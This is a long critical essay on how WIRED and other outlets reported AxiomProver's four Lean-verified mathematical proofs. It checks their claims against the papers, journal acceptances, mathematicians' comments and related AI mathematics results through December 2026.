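Knight wrote that AxiomProver had not solved any of the most famous or most lucrative problems in mathematics. This caveat was correct, and it was the most important one in the article because the headline alone might have led readers to imagine a result like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Knight also mentioned that Google had demonstrated a similar approach in 2024 with a system called AlphaProof, so he did not give Axiom sole credit for the idea of combining AI with formal proof.

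He then weakened the main caveat by adding that AxiomProver had answered questions that had stumped experts for years. This reasonably describes Chen's experience with his own conjecture, but it is doubtful for Fel's. It can't be true of the other two problems, because Axiom's mathematicians had only just written them down.

The caveat described what AxiomProver had done by February, not what AI in general would go on to do. In May, OpenAI announced its solution to Erdős's problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Lichtenberg called the problem one of Erdős's most famous open questions. Axiom's four problems look smaller next to it, but that does not make Knight's description of them less accurate.

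### Does Lean help an AI find new methods?

Knight said that AxiomProver differs from an ordinary AI model because it can verify its proofs in Lean, and that this lets it develop new ways of solving problems instead of just searching the literature. The claim that the system does more than look up answers should be separated from the claim that Lean is the reason.

The papers are some evidence that AxiomProver does more than look up answers. No proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture or Fel's conjecture seems to have been published before, so the system could not have copied one.

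But "new ways of solving problems" is too strong. The proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture relies on nineteenth-century lemmas, and finding them was part of the achievement. Chen and colleagues' paper on the proof describes a workflow in which AI helps with "retrieval, reformulation, and formal verification". Retrieval is much closer to searching the literature than Knight's contrast suggests. There is nothing wrong with that, since much good mathematics consists of noticing that an old tool fits a new problem.

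Checking a proof in Lean cannot make its method new. The article conflates correctness with novelty, and the dead-ends paper is the obvious counterexample.

A better version of the argument is that a system that can test its own attempts can try unusual ones more safely, because Lean will reject those that fail. Without a checker, it is safer to stay close to arguments that people already trust. Lean could well make an AI more inventive in this way, and this may be what Knight had in mind. The four papers don't test the idea, because none of them compares AxiomProver with a version that lacks Lean. The best idea in the papers, the Jacobi-symbol strategy, also provides little evidence for it, because AxiomProver found the strategy before anyone asked it for a Lean proof. AxiomProver may have been using Lean internally at that stage, but Chen and colleagues do not say so.

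Ignoring the literature isn't an advantage for a system either. In the print version of his interview with Physics Today, Ono said that one of the ways AI can lighten a mathematician's work is by making sure that he doesn't "miss out on a reference in the literature". That kind of help would have been useful to Axiom with dead ends.

### A "new paradigm for proving theorems"

Ono told WIRED that the Chen–Gendron proof represented "a new paradigm for proving theorems", a phrase that wal.sh repeats. This is an opinion, so no paper could confirm or refute it, but readers can compare it with what Ono and his colleagues wrote and said elsewhere.

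In the paper, they call the same result a "proof of principle for a research workflow", in which a mathematician poses a conjecture and AI assists. This more modest description fits better because people chose which lemma to formalize and wrote the final argument. In May, Ono told Axios that the new part was combining a conventional mathematical paper with a formal proof certificate. He said Axiom was, to its knowledge, the first company to bring this model explicitly into the journals. His claim is about how to publish and check mathematics, so it could be true even if people had found all the proofs.

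Axiom's later work mostly follows that narrower model. In its list of selected publications, Axiom Math describes nine papers from September and October 2026. For seven of them, the only role it gives AxiomProver is formalizing or verifying the results. The proof of a conjecture by Bachmann and van Ittersum took "weeks of human–AI collaboration". The company says that AxiomProver developed the mathematics autonomously for only one paper, on the Collatz conjecture, in which the system improved the bounds in a recent theorem by Lech Mazur. These descriptions are short and may leave out some of what the system contributed. Still, Axiom does not seem to work usually as it did in the WIRED article's opening story, in which a problem raised at a reception was proved by morning.

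### Secure software and other commercial uses

Knight also wrote that the same techniques could help people develop software more resistant to certain kinds of cyberattack, by using AI to verify that code is reliable. Hong told him that mathematics is a testing ground for reality and that Axiom expected important uses with high commercial value.

These were forecasts. None of the four papers contains a proof about a computer program, so they show only that AxiomProver can write long Lean proofs, which is one of the abilities the job requires. The forecasts are still plausible. Suppose a program copies incoming messages into a fixed block of memory without checking their length. An attacker can then send a message that is too long and overwrite whatever is stored next to the block. Testing covers only the messages somebody thought of trying. A proof that the program never writes outside the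 block covers every possible message, so it rules out this attack, provided that the mathematical model of the program matches the real program.

The same proof would not protect against a stolen password or any weakness that the specification omits, so Knight was right to limit the claim to "certain kinds". Five days later, Harvey wrote that the techniques could soon verify that software is "immune to hacking", which no proof of this sort can do.

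Writing the specification is a serious problem in practice. *Scaling Past Informal AI*, Web Directions' summary of a podcast interview with Hong, covers both the difficulty of specifications and her view that hardware and software verification are critical markets. With Fel's conjecture, Axiom's mathematicians could start from a precise, published statement. Few programs come with a comparably precise specification, so people have to work out what the software should do before an AI can prove that it does it.

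By June, Hong's commercial forecast had some support. Lichtenberg reported that Axiom had about 40 people and had customers in fields such as finance, cybersecurity, and software and hardware development. This is evidence that companies want such tools, but it doesn't yet show that the tools have made software safer.

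## Retellings in English, Spanish and Italian

Other websites began summarising the WIRED report on the day it came out. Several of these retellings are useless as sources on mathematics, but readers heard about the four proofs partly through them. Most repeat the idea in WIRED's subheading that the results were a sign of AI's "steadily advancing reasoning capabilities", and only a few explain any of the mathematics.

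### Spanish and Italian

Seven web searches in Spanish found no report of the four proofs, and six in Italian found one site that reported them. The searches did not check Spanish newspapers, most Italian newspapers, or mathematicians' columns and blogs by name, so they may well have missed reports in both languages.

The Italian site, AI-RADAR, published an undated, three-paragraph article titled *AI unlocks mathematics*. The surviving text is in English, except for the comment box, which is still in Italian and shows no comments. The article names no source, identifies none of the problems, quotes no mathematicians and does not mention Lean. Its wording is close to WIRED's subheading, but WIRED's "steadily advancing" capabilities have become "a significant step forward".

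The last paragraph discusses the hardware and staff a company would need to run "similar solutions" on its own premises, and recommends AI-RADAR's guides on the subject. Axiom Math described AxiomProver in February as an in-house system, so this advice had little to do with the news.

The Italian financial daily Il Sole 24 Ore published a much better article, but about a different Axiom tool, Axplorer. In *Axplorer, the AI that tries to bring mathematical research*, Saporiti explained the tool through the puzzle of how many connections one can draw between a given number of points without four of them forming a closed ring. With four points the answer is four, a triangle plus one connection to the remaining point. An earlier method, PatternBoost, listed every pair of points in a network, connected or not, while Axplorer lists only the connections. According to Axiom, this reduced the attempts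 needed for an optimal solution from 116 million to 2.6 million, and a run costs three dollars.

Saporiti then asked whether it would really work, and answered by citing Geordie Williamson, a co-creator of PatternBoost. Williamson, who had not yet tried the tool, had told MIT Technology Review that the significance of the improvements was still unclear. Saporiti did not consult an Italian mathematician, though the article has an Italian connection in Alberto Alfarano, who trained at the Milan Polytechnic and heads Axiom's technical staff. Williamson's opinion, though secondhand, showed readers that someone who understood the method was reserving judgement. AI-RADAR gave its readers no comparable opinion.

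The only trace of Spanish is on a site called dataqbs, where a June summary of a podcast interview with Hong links to a Spanish version. The interview is not about the four proofs.

### A list of 109 problems

AInauten News' *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems* (2026) appeared on 4 February with WIRED as its only source. According to this summary, the four problems came from "the IMO list", a collection of 109 challenges that top mathematicians consider intractable. Axiom's success rate was therefore around 3.7%.

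Neither the WIRED report nor Axiom's papers contain such a list. IMO normally stands for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems. The organisers have the solutions before the contest starts, so these are not unsolved problems in WIRED's sense. The initials may have come from Knight's mention of Google's AlphaProof, which became known for its results on Olympiad problems. The number 109 has no apparent source.

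The percentage makes the invented list more convincing because 4 divided by 109 is indeed 3.67%. No such list exists, but AInauten News based its commentary on the figure and reminded readers that 96% of the list remained unsolved. A real success rate would have been worth knowing, since people selected the problems, but calculating it would require a count of the problems that AxiomProver tried and failed to solve.

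*AI Math Startup Cracks 4 Previously Unsolved Problems* (2026), a short summary dated 5 February, states that the specific problems are "not disclosed", although WIRED had described all four and the papers were on arXiv. It also contrasts specialised mathematical AI with language models that predict text, although Axiom Math described its own approach as combining generative methods with formal verification.

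These two summaries and the one on AI-RADAR probably draw on little more than WIRED's headline and subheading. Those two lines supply the company's name, the number four, the word "long-standing" and the remark about reasoning. Almost everything else in the three summaries is general background or wrong.

### An "Unspecified Topology Problem"

*A Historic Leap in Automated Reasoning*, an unsigned article, is much longer and gets many details of Chen and Ono's story right, so its mistakes are harder to spot. It announces four solved problems and then summarises AxiomProver's achievements in a four-row table: the Chen–Gendron conjecture, Fel's conjecture, the Putnam competition, and an "Unspecified Topology Problem" whose details are "pending peer review".

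The table's last two rows cover Putnam problems instead of the results on dead ends and primes. The Putnam problems were never open, since the people who set them knew the answers. The table also compares its "12/12" with a median human score of 0 to 1, but the human score is out of 120 because each problem is worth ten points.

The topology problem appears in neither WIRED nor the papers. Both missing results are in number theory, and the article's blurb mentions only "algebraic geometry and number theory". The note about peer review makes it look as if the information for that row was unavailable, but Axiom had made both papers public. Another retelling, *Axiom Math's AI System Solves Unsolved Problems and Advances Automated Proofs*, lists all four problems roughly correctly.

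Some of the other errors begin with a real sentence:

- The article gives Chen the remark that AxiomProver had found something "all the humans had missed". In WIRED this was Ono's remark. It is worth more coming from Chen, who had posed the problem and did not work for the company.
- Ono supposedly told reporters that the AI had not yet solved the Riemann hypothesis but had "found answers to questions that have stumped experts for years". WIRED contains no such quotation. It does contain a passage in Knight's own voice with the same two halves, first that AxiomProver had not solved the most famous problems and then that it had answered questions that stumped experts. Knight's caveat seems to have turned into a quotation from Ono.
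- The table lists "Ramanujan connection found" among AxiomProver's results. WIRED had reported that Fel's conjecture involves Ramanujan's formulas, not that the system discovered this. Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono had proved the connection in 2025.
- Ono is said to have given Chen a "complete, formally verified proof" the morning after they spoke. This is WIRED's own overstatement in stronger words, since Lean checked only one lemma.

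The article also reports reactions from the mathematician Terence Tao and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It quotes neither directly and does not indicate where they gave their views. WIRED did not mention either man.

### "A Math Problem No Human Could Crack"

Harvey's eWeek article has the boldest headline. eWeek published it on 9 February, after it first ran in a newsletter called The Neuron. The article covers only Fel's conjecture and quotes no mathematicians.

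Most of the account below the headline is accurate. Harvey lists the three input files, quotes the one-line instruction and names the method of exponential generating functions, apparently following Axiom's post of 5 February. Harvey compares the method to turning LEGO blocks into Play-Doh, reshaping them and turning them back, which conveys fairly well why a change of form can help. The article's phrase "smoother continuous functions" is less helpful, because AxiomProver used Mathlib's formal power series, which are essentially lists of coefficients.

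Harvey's article contradicts its headline, which implies that nobody could solve the problem, not just that nobody had. Harvey writes that the problem had been "sitting in the research literature waiting for someone (or something) to crack it". Axiom Math had called the conjecture "unresolved", and had chosen it partly because it seemed close enough to existing theory to have a clean answer. Two days before the headline appeared, Lean users in the forum discussion that Nguyễn started had doubted that anyone but Fel had tried to solve it.

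The closest match to the headline in WIRED is Ono's remark about what all the humans had missed, but he was talking about the Chen–Gendron conjecture. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Axiom's AI system solves four complex math problems* (2026) also reports that the conjecture in algebraic geometry "had eluded human mathematicians", which is defensible because Chen had tried and failed to prove it.

Harvey also presents the result as the moment when AI went from solving known problems faster to discovering "something genuinely new". The proof was new, but the formula was Fel's and had been in print for years. Axiom's more restrained post noted that the work was "not a sweeping claim about automating research" and concluded that such projects are usually limited by the quality and breadth of the shared library. Harvey left out both points. Readers would have learned from the second how much the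 machine's proof owed to the people who had written Mathlib.

### Five years, twenty years, generations

None of the four problems had been publicly open for much more than five years, but the retellings give a wide range of ages:

- The Biggish's *Axiom's AI solves four unsolved math problems, turns conjectures into theorems* gives five years for the Chen–Gendron conjecture, which is correct.
- wal.sh calls Fel's conjecture "decade-old", about twice its real age.
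- Value the Markets' *Axiom Math and Its AI Revolution in Solving Complex Mathematical Problems* reports that at least four conjectures had been open "for decades", and that one in number theory had lasted 20 years.
- AInauten News refers to problems that have "stumped generations of mathematicians".

These sites may not have copied from one another. WIRED wrote "long-standing" without giving a number of years, so a writer who didn't look up the dates could have guessed one, and the mention of Ramanujan's century-old notebook may have encouraged high guesses. The 20-year conjecture doesn't match any of the four proofs.

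Value the Markets attributes its statement to Axiom, using the verbs "asserts" and "claims". This makes things worse, because it credits the company with a boast that its own papers contradict. Attribution is usually good practice, and Techmeme used it well.

As it happens, something about one of the four really was decades old, but it was Mirsky's answer and not the question.

### Caution in the wrong place

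Dohler, the Ericsson executive, was more sceptical than most and used the word "claims" throughout. He mainly doubted the proofs' correctness, which Lean had mostly settled. He described the results as "machine-produced proof drafts", expected people to spend weeks or months checking each one, and wrote that researchers in the WIRED story had accepted the theorem "only after careful scrutiny". WIRED reported no such period of scrutiny and said that Ono had the proof the next morning.

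The post also proposes a business, FormalProof Labs, that would formally verify proofs suggested by a machine, though AxiomProver already combined those two steps.

Dohler was still right that the papers needed human readers, but months spent checking the dead-ends proof would not have turned up Mirsky's theorem.

The Biggish does raise the danger of overlooking earlier work. Its article is a fairly faithful summary of WIRED's. It adds, without naming a source, that 15 problems posed by Paul Erdős had gone from open to solved since Christmas 2025, with 11 of the solutions crediting AI, and that, according to Tao, AI often finds and completes earlier work. The article does not apply Tao's observation to Axiom's four results, though a reader who took it seriously would have asked whether any of them was already known.

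### The claims side by side

The table compares WIRED and six of the retellings with the record as it stood after Soundararajan pointed out Mirsky's theorem. It has no row for Spanish because the searches found no Spanish report.

| Outlet | Number of problems | Age | Difficulty | Autonomy | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The papers and the later correction | Four results, one of them already known | About five years for two conjectures; the other two questions were new | Little evidence of sustained attempts by others | AxiomProver found the key ideas; people chose the problems and wrote the papers | Lean checked three main theorems and one lemma |
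| WIRED | Four | Five years for Chen–Gendron; "long-standing" in general | Stumped experts for years | Fel's conjecture proved entirely by the system | Proofs verified in Lean |
| AI-RADAR (Italian site, English text) | Four | No figure | "Long resisted researchers' efforts" | Not discussed | Not mentioned |
| AInauten News (English) | Four out of an invented 109 | "Generations" | "Intractable" | Not discussed | Not mentioned |
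| Harvey (English) | One | No figure | No human could solve it | Autonomous, from three input files | Every step checked in Lean |
| *A Historic Leap in Automated Reasoning* (English) | Four, but only two of the real ones named | Five years for Chen–Gendron | Had "stalled experts" | Fel's conjecture proved autonomously | "Full formal proof" of Chen–Gendron |
| The Biggish (English) | Four | Five years for Chen–Gendron | Blocked working mathematicians, but not at Fields Medal level | A complete proof of Fel's conjecture | All proofs verified in Lean |
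| Dohler (English) | Four, as a claim | Five years for one | Had "resisted proof" | AI drafts that people then vet | Mechanical checks "where possible", then months of review |

The most common distortion is exaggerated difficulty, which usually begins with WIRED's "long-standing" and "stumped experts for years". The mistaken claim that Lean checked the whole Chen–Gendron proof also comes from WIRED, so even a careful summary like the one in The Biggish repeats it. The invented list, the topology problem and the 20-year conjecture each occur only once. These mistakes are more embarrassing, but readers can catch them by checking the WIRED article, which doesn't help with the mistakes that WIRED made first.

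None of the six retellings describes the result on dead ends or the one on primes. Five of them still give the total as four, so when one of the four turned out to be old, their readers could not have known which one to discount.

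## Journal referees and mathematicians outside the company

Journal referees had to read the papers, which most of the people who retold the WIRED report had probably not opened. On 26 May 2026, Axios reported, using figures from Axiom, that five journals had accepted papers built on AxiomProver's proofs, eight papers were on arXiv, and six more were on the way. Axios named neither the papers nor the journals, so its readers couldn't tell how many of the four February papers had been accepted.

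### Which papers, and which journals

The total of eight consists of the four from February, *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026) from March, *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) and *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026) from April, and *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (2026) from May.

| Paper | Field | Evidence of a journal |
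|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Algebraic geometry, number theory | The July version thanks a referee |
| Fel's conjecture | Combinatorics, commutative algebra | In print in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* |
| Dead ends | Number theory | None, since Axiom decided not to submit it |
| Partially regular primes | Number theory | Axiom's post has a link labelled "Journal" |
| *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* | Number theory | None found |
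| *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* | Representation theory, combinatorics | None found |
| *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* | Combinatorics | None found |
| *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* | Combinatorics | Reportedly accepted by a Romanian journal |

The paper on Fel's conjecture is the only one confirmed as published. Ono's university page lists the paper, by Chen and colleagues, in volume 224 of the combinatorics journal. This refutes a cryptocurrency site's claim that no acceptance had been confirmed, but Axiom is still the only source for the count of five.

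The rest is inference. Backlist's *AxiomProver-generated math papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals*, an aggregator's summary of the announcement, places the five papers in algebraic geometry, representation theory, number theory and combinatorics. The Chen–Gendron paper is probably among them, because it is the only one of the eight obviously connected to algebraic geometry. Its authors were still revising it in July, which is a little late for a paper accepted by May but not unusual. The "Journal" link on the post by Axiom Math suggests that a journal has also accepted the paper on partially regular primes, though perhaps after May.

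Because Axiom held back the dead-ends paper, at most three of the five acceptances can be for the four February papers. One of the others may be for *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*. According to traeai's *什么是 Annals of Acad. Rom. Sci*, a machine-written page in Chinese, the Annals of the Academy of Romanian Scientists accepted it. The page carries a warning that AI may generate inaccurate information, so the acceptance is unconfirmed. If the page is right, Axios's description "leading journals" was generous, because the Romanian journal is much less prominent than the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory*, which the description does suit.

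The likeliest count is therefore three of the February four, with one of them certain.

### A paper that counts its failures

Unlike the February papers, the May paper records how often AxiomProver failed. *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* reports that the system got ten separate tasks, each to formalize and prove one conjecture, and succeeded with six. It also found a counterexample, at n = 4, to part of a published conjecture, which stated that the coefficients of certain polynomials are log-concave (the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours).

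Six out of ten is more informative than four out of an unknown number. It still isn't a general success rate, because the ten conjectures are about closely related polynomials, and a method that works for one may well work for several. But mathematicians can learn something from it about the system's limits, which was one purpose of the test, according to the paper.

The main theorem of the paper about Ramanujan's function τ(n) is that almost no primes are values of τ(n), provided that the abc conjecture is true. That conjecture, unproved when the paper appeared, concerns the prime factors of whole numbers that satisfy a + b = c. AxiomProver also had permission to assume a proposition from an earlier paper. Lean therefore checked only that the theorem holds if the abc conjecture and the earlier proposition do. A reader has to confirm that the system translated both assumptions and the conclusion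 correctly, because a false assumption could make the proof worthless.

AxiomProver had finished with the first theorem in *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* before the authors had settled the content of the second and third, so they gave it those as a separate task. This is closer to ordinary collaboration than the February experiments were, because people were still working out what to prove while the system worked on the part they had already stated.

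### What the referees could judge

For a paper of this kind, the kernel has already done much of the checking that referees find most tedious. They still have to judge whether the exposition is right, whether the result is new, and whether anyone will want to read the paper.

Chen and colleagues thank the anonymous referees of the paper on Fel's conjecture for "helpful corrections". They also thank Amdeberhan and Fel for discussions, so Fel was in contact with them, though he has not commented in public. The Lean proof did not need correcting, but people wrote the paper, and some errors remain in the preprint that contains these acknowledgements. Its definition of C_n has the signs reversed, so it gives −15ⁿ for the semigroup ⟨3, 5⟩, while the worked example correctly has 15ⁿ. In the formula for K_3, the coefficient of G_1 is a third of what it should be, so for ⟨3, 5⟩ the printed formula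 gives about 2,004 instead of 2,531.25.

Neither slip affects the theorem or its proof, and the journal may have fixed both. Such slips are typical when people copy long formulas between papers, but they are a good reason not to treat the certificate for solution.lean as a certificate for the article.

The revision of the Chen–Gendron paper mostly changed the description of the result. Chen and colleagues added a sentence to the abstract emphasising that Lean had checked the combinatorial identity "and not the geometric results". They also explained that the Lean version of F_k(a) contains no symbol for rounding down because division of natural numbers in Lean already rounds down. A referee who knew geometry but not Lean might well have asked for such changes, though Chen and colleagues don't attribute them to anyone.

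The revision is still not quite right on this point. Its appendix describes Lemma 2.5 as "equivalently, the number-theoretic content" of the conjecture. But the conjecture is about whether N_k(n) is odd or even, which the lemma alone does not show.

Acceptance by a journal is better evidence of novelty and interest than anything in the WIRED report, because editors normally choose referees who have no stake in the result. It is not conclusive, because referees also miss earlier work, and nobody will know whether they would have recognised Mirsky's theorem behind the dead ends. The referees also judged complete papers, with human explanations, examples and connections to other mathematics, so they were not approving AxiomProver's work alone.

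### Comment in public

Mathematicians with no link to Axiom have said little publicly about the proofs. The most consequential response, Soundararajan's message about Mirsky, was a correction rather than a review. The fullest discussion, which Nguyễn started on the Lean forum, is almost entirely about Fel's conjecture.

In that discussion, Thomas Browning's doubts were about the importance of the problem, while Kevin Buzzard's defence was about the fact that a machine had solved it, so their views conflict less than they seem to. The proof is evidence that AxiomProver can do original mathematics, but weak evidence of how well it would do on a problem that many people had tried.

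Timothy Chow offered a more specific defence of Axiom. He suggested that the proof might have required fluent use of a wider and deeper range of earlier results than AI solutions to Erdős's problems had, which could be a sign of progress even if the conjecture was not harder. He compared two ways of doing mathematics to MacGyver, the television hero who improvises with whatever is lying around, and the Borg, the Star Trek villains who assimilate everything they meet. He thought Axiom's claim sounded more like the Borg.

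Chow did not know whether this was true, and the proofs don't give it much support. The proofs of Fel's conjecture and the Chen–Gendron conjecture look more like MacGyver's resourceful use of existing tools. The main ideas in the first are exponential series and comparing coefficients. For the second, AxiomProver found the right old lemmas and combined them cleverly.

Adam Topaz tested the wrong file before making his harsh remark about theory building, and it was probably the one for the Chen–Gendron proof. The library modules it needed cover finite sums, remainders and simple inequalities. That fits Lemma 2.5, whereas the results about dead ends and primes need estimates for large numbers. If so, his remark is the only technical comment from the forum on any of the other three results. It is a fair criticism of the file, but the file omits the Jacobi symbols, which were AxiomProver's best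 idea.

Another participant, Bryan Wang, quoted an essay by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Gowers, following Michael Atiyah, argued that mathematicians remember results they can organise coherently and explain concisely, and that few people study a result that fits into no larger framework, even if it solves a famous problem. By this standard the Chen–Gendron result has an advantage over the theorem on primes, because geometers already had a use for the parity it determines. Fel's formula fits mainly into his own work on semigroups.

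### First Proof

On 5 February, the day after the WIRED report, eleven mathematicians launched the First Proof challenge. They published ten lemmas from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems about a week to prove them. This avoided the main weakness of Axiom's experiments, because AI companies could not choose problems that suited their systems.

The first results were poor. In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reported for Scientific American that language models had given confident proofs of all ten lemmas in the organisers' own trials, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two. The models failed to fill in the gaps in the proof of another lemma, even though an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of it.

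OpenAI did better with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first thought six of its ten attempts were probably correct. Six days later, the company lowered this to at least five in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), with others still under review. It had thought its proof of the second problem was correct until the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis showed otherwise. By April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that the entrants had solved more than half of the problems, with varying degrees of autonomy.

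OpenAI's experts read a proof of the second problem and thought it was probably right, but it was wrong. If AxiomProver had produced the same argument, Lean would have rejected it at the faulty step. OpenAI's staff also sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Howlett that once people are involved it is hard to judge how much of a solution is theirs. Axiom addresses this fairly well, at least for the Lean stage, by publishing the files it gave the system.

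First Proof was a better test of range than the four February proofs. Its organisers wanted problems that needed some originality as well as standard techniques, while Axiom's mathematicians looked for problems within reach of Mathlib. The February proofs are more certain to be correct than most First Proof entries were, but they show less about what the system could do with a problem someone else had picked.

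Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, another organiser, said that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". He meant this as a limitation, since he and his colleagues are trying to build the mathematics of this century. He was talking about First Proof, not Axiom, but the description fits the Chen–Gendron proof almost literally, though nineteenth-century tools were the right ones for its question about counting pairs.

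### Old answers to Erdős's problems

The other public measure of AI's progress that winter was a website listing 1,179 problems posed by Paul Erdős. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) begins with Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University, who thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to an existing solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

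By February, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 of the problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 without anyone noticing. In at least two cases, a language model had constructed an original proof for a previously unsolved problem with little human help.

These figures are the best argument for the February results. If original proofs with little human help were that rare among a hundred AI-assisted solutions, two more, of the Chen–Gendron and Fel conjectures, were a real addition to the evidence. Erdős problems can be just as obscure as these conjectures. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that most of them are isolated questions whose solutions need not have wider implications. Solutions to the more obscure Erdős problems are rarely worth submitting to a journal, but a good journal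 accepted the proof of Fel's conjecture.

AxiomProver proved the dead-ends result without the earlier proof being known to Axiom, and a person later found the old paper. In the usual Erdős story, the AI is the one that finds an old answer to a problem people thought was open. Sawhney's instinct to distrust a problem that looks too approachable would have been useful at Axiom, whose mathematicians were deliberately looking for approachable problems.

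Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual AI result so far. He did not mention Axiom, but Browning had made a milder version of this complaint about Fel's conjecture five days earlier. Howlett also noted that no major mathematics journal had yet published a peer-reviewed proof that cited the use of a language model. Several mathematicians, he wrote, expected this to change in 2026, and Axiom's acceptances were part of that change.

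### What Tao, Venkatesh and Avigad said about the field

Quanta Magazine's April article mentions Axiom only in passing, as one of several startups hiring mathematicians and producing a steady stream of results. The mathematicians Quanta interviewed talked about AI in mathematics as a whole, but several of their views are relevant to Axiom's work.

Terence Tao said that current systems are very good at searching long lists of problems for the easy ones, and that their scattered successes lie in "a big sea of unreported failures". The February papers are open to this criticism because Axiom did not publish how many problems AxiomProver had tried. The May paper, with its ten tasks, partly addresses it. So does Tao's earlier project with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs to search for mathematical objects. The project tried 67 problems, improved on the best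 known result for 23, equalled it for 36, and fell short on the other eight.

Tao also strongly supports the kind of checking that Axiom does with Lean. He told the magazine that AI without validation is too unreliable for any serious use, and that for the first time it seemed possible to formalize a significant fraction of mathematics with AI. The same article describes how Ernest Ryu of UCLA had to check ChatGPT's work himself when he used it to prove that a well-known optimization method always converges, a question that had been open for 42 years. The chatbot kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and he spent about 12 hours over three days separating the good steps from the bad to prove a simplified version. He had the full result a few days later.

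Ryu also said that his problem was not the most important one, but that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. Similarly, the proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture mattered to at least the two geometers whose theorems depended on it, and the proof of Fel's conjecture mattered to Fel and perhaps a few others.

In the view of Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, companies are interested because people in business have recognised that the key to general intelligence is to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. That is close to Axiom's pitch to investors. Avigad co-wrote the 2015 paper that described Lean, so he knows that precision well and is naturally sympathetic to it.

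Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study was more worried. He agreed with Tao that AI would have a large effect, but feared that mathematicians would lose direct experience of understanding. AxiomProver's proofs illustrate this concern, since readers of the February papers get an explanation only because Axiom's mathematicians extracted one from the code. If Lean proofs become much easier to produce than papers, fewer of them will be explained this way.

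Journals have a more immediate problem with low-quality submissions. Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame told the magazine that he despaired of the "ocean of slop" overwhelming journals. A Lean certificate would let an editor reject a false proof without asking a referee to find the mistake. It would not screen out correct proofs of dull or already known theorems, which systems like AxiomProver could produce in large numbers.

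### Ono's own account

Ken Ono speaks for Axiom, so his interview with Physics Today in April is not independent comment, but it is useful because he describes having been a sceptic. He doubted that AI could help with research until May 2025, when he attended a meeting in Berkeley where mathematicians were writing hard problems to test it. There he found that a version of ChatGPT could identify the right papers in his own fields, even when it got the answer wrong. He thought a beginning graduate student would need months to reach that level.

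Ono said he was depressed that June and July. He took some comfort in the last 3 to 5% of the work on a paper, when a mathematician has to find an elegant new argument or do a calculation that a language model can't look up. But he wondered if his career had been reduced to finding problems where that last part was all he could contribute. He recovered when he began to see AI as a way to hand off routine work, such as proving minor lemmas and restating what is already known.

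He distinguished three kinds of AI. He compared language models to librarians, and asked whether anyone would want their librarian to be their neurosurgeon. Verification tools such as Lean were, to him, like a mathematics teacher who checks the work. The third kind looks for patterns that people cannot see, and he thought it had produced AI's greatest scientific successes so far.

The February results do not fit neatly into this scheme. Finding the lemmas of Eisenstein and Gauss–Schering was partly a librarian's job, but seeing that they applied to a question about flat surfaces was part of the small creative share that Ono had hoped to keep for himself. Unfortunately, the interviewer did not ask him about this.

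Ono also said that he does not want to remove people from judging mathematics and does not champion scientists who use AI to publish three times as many papers as their colleagues. Less than a month later, Axiom told Axios how many papers it had in journals, on arXiv and in the pipeline. A count of papers is the kind of measure Ono had said he did not have in mind, though reporting one does not contradict him if the papers are good.

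When Axios asked Ono about OpenAI's solution of Erdős's unit distance problem, announced the week before, he called it exciting and described Axiom's work as "complementary, but different". He meant that Axiom paired a readable paper with a Lean proof. That distinction is fair, but it also let him avoid comparing the problems themselves, and the one OpenAI had solved was much more famous.

### The comparison by December 2026

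Axiom's later work drew a clearer response from outside the company. In October, its mathematicians proved a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis for a large family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function, and AxiomProver formalized the proof. According to Axiom Math, the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used the result the next day to make a major step towards Emil Artin's conjecture on primitive roots. No outside mathematician is known to have made use of any of the four February proofs so quickly.

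The field was moving fast by then. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong in early December, djbinder (2026) took the 100 open problems in mathematics that papers mention most often and counted 32 as resolved in the previous six months.
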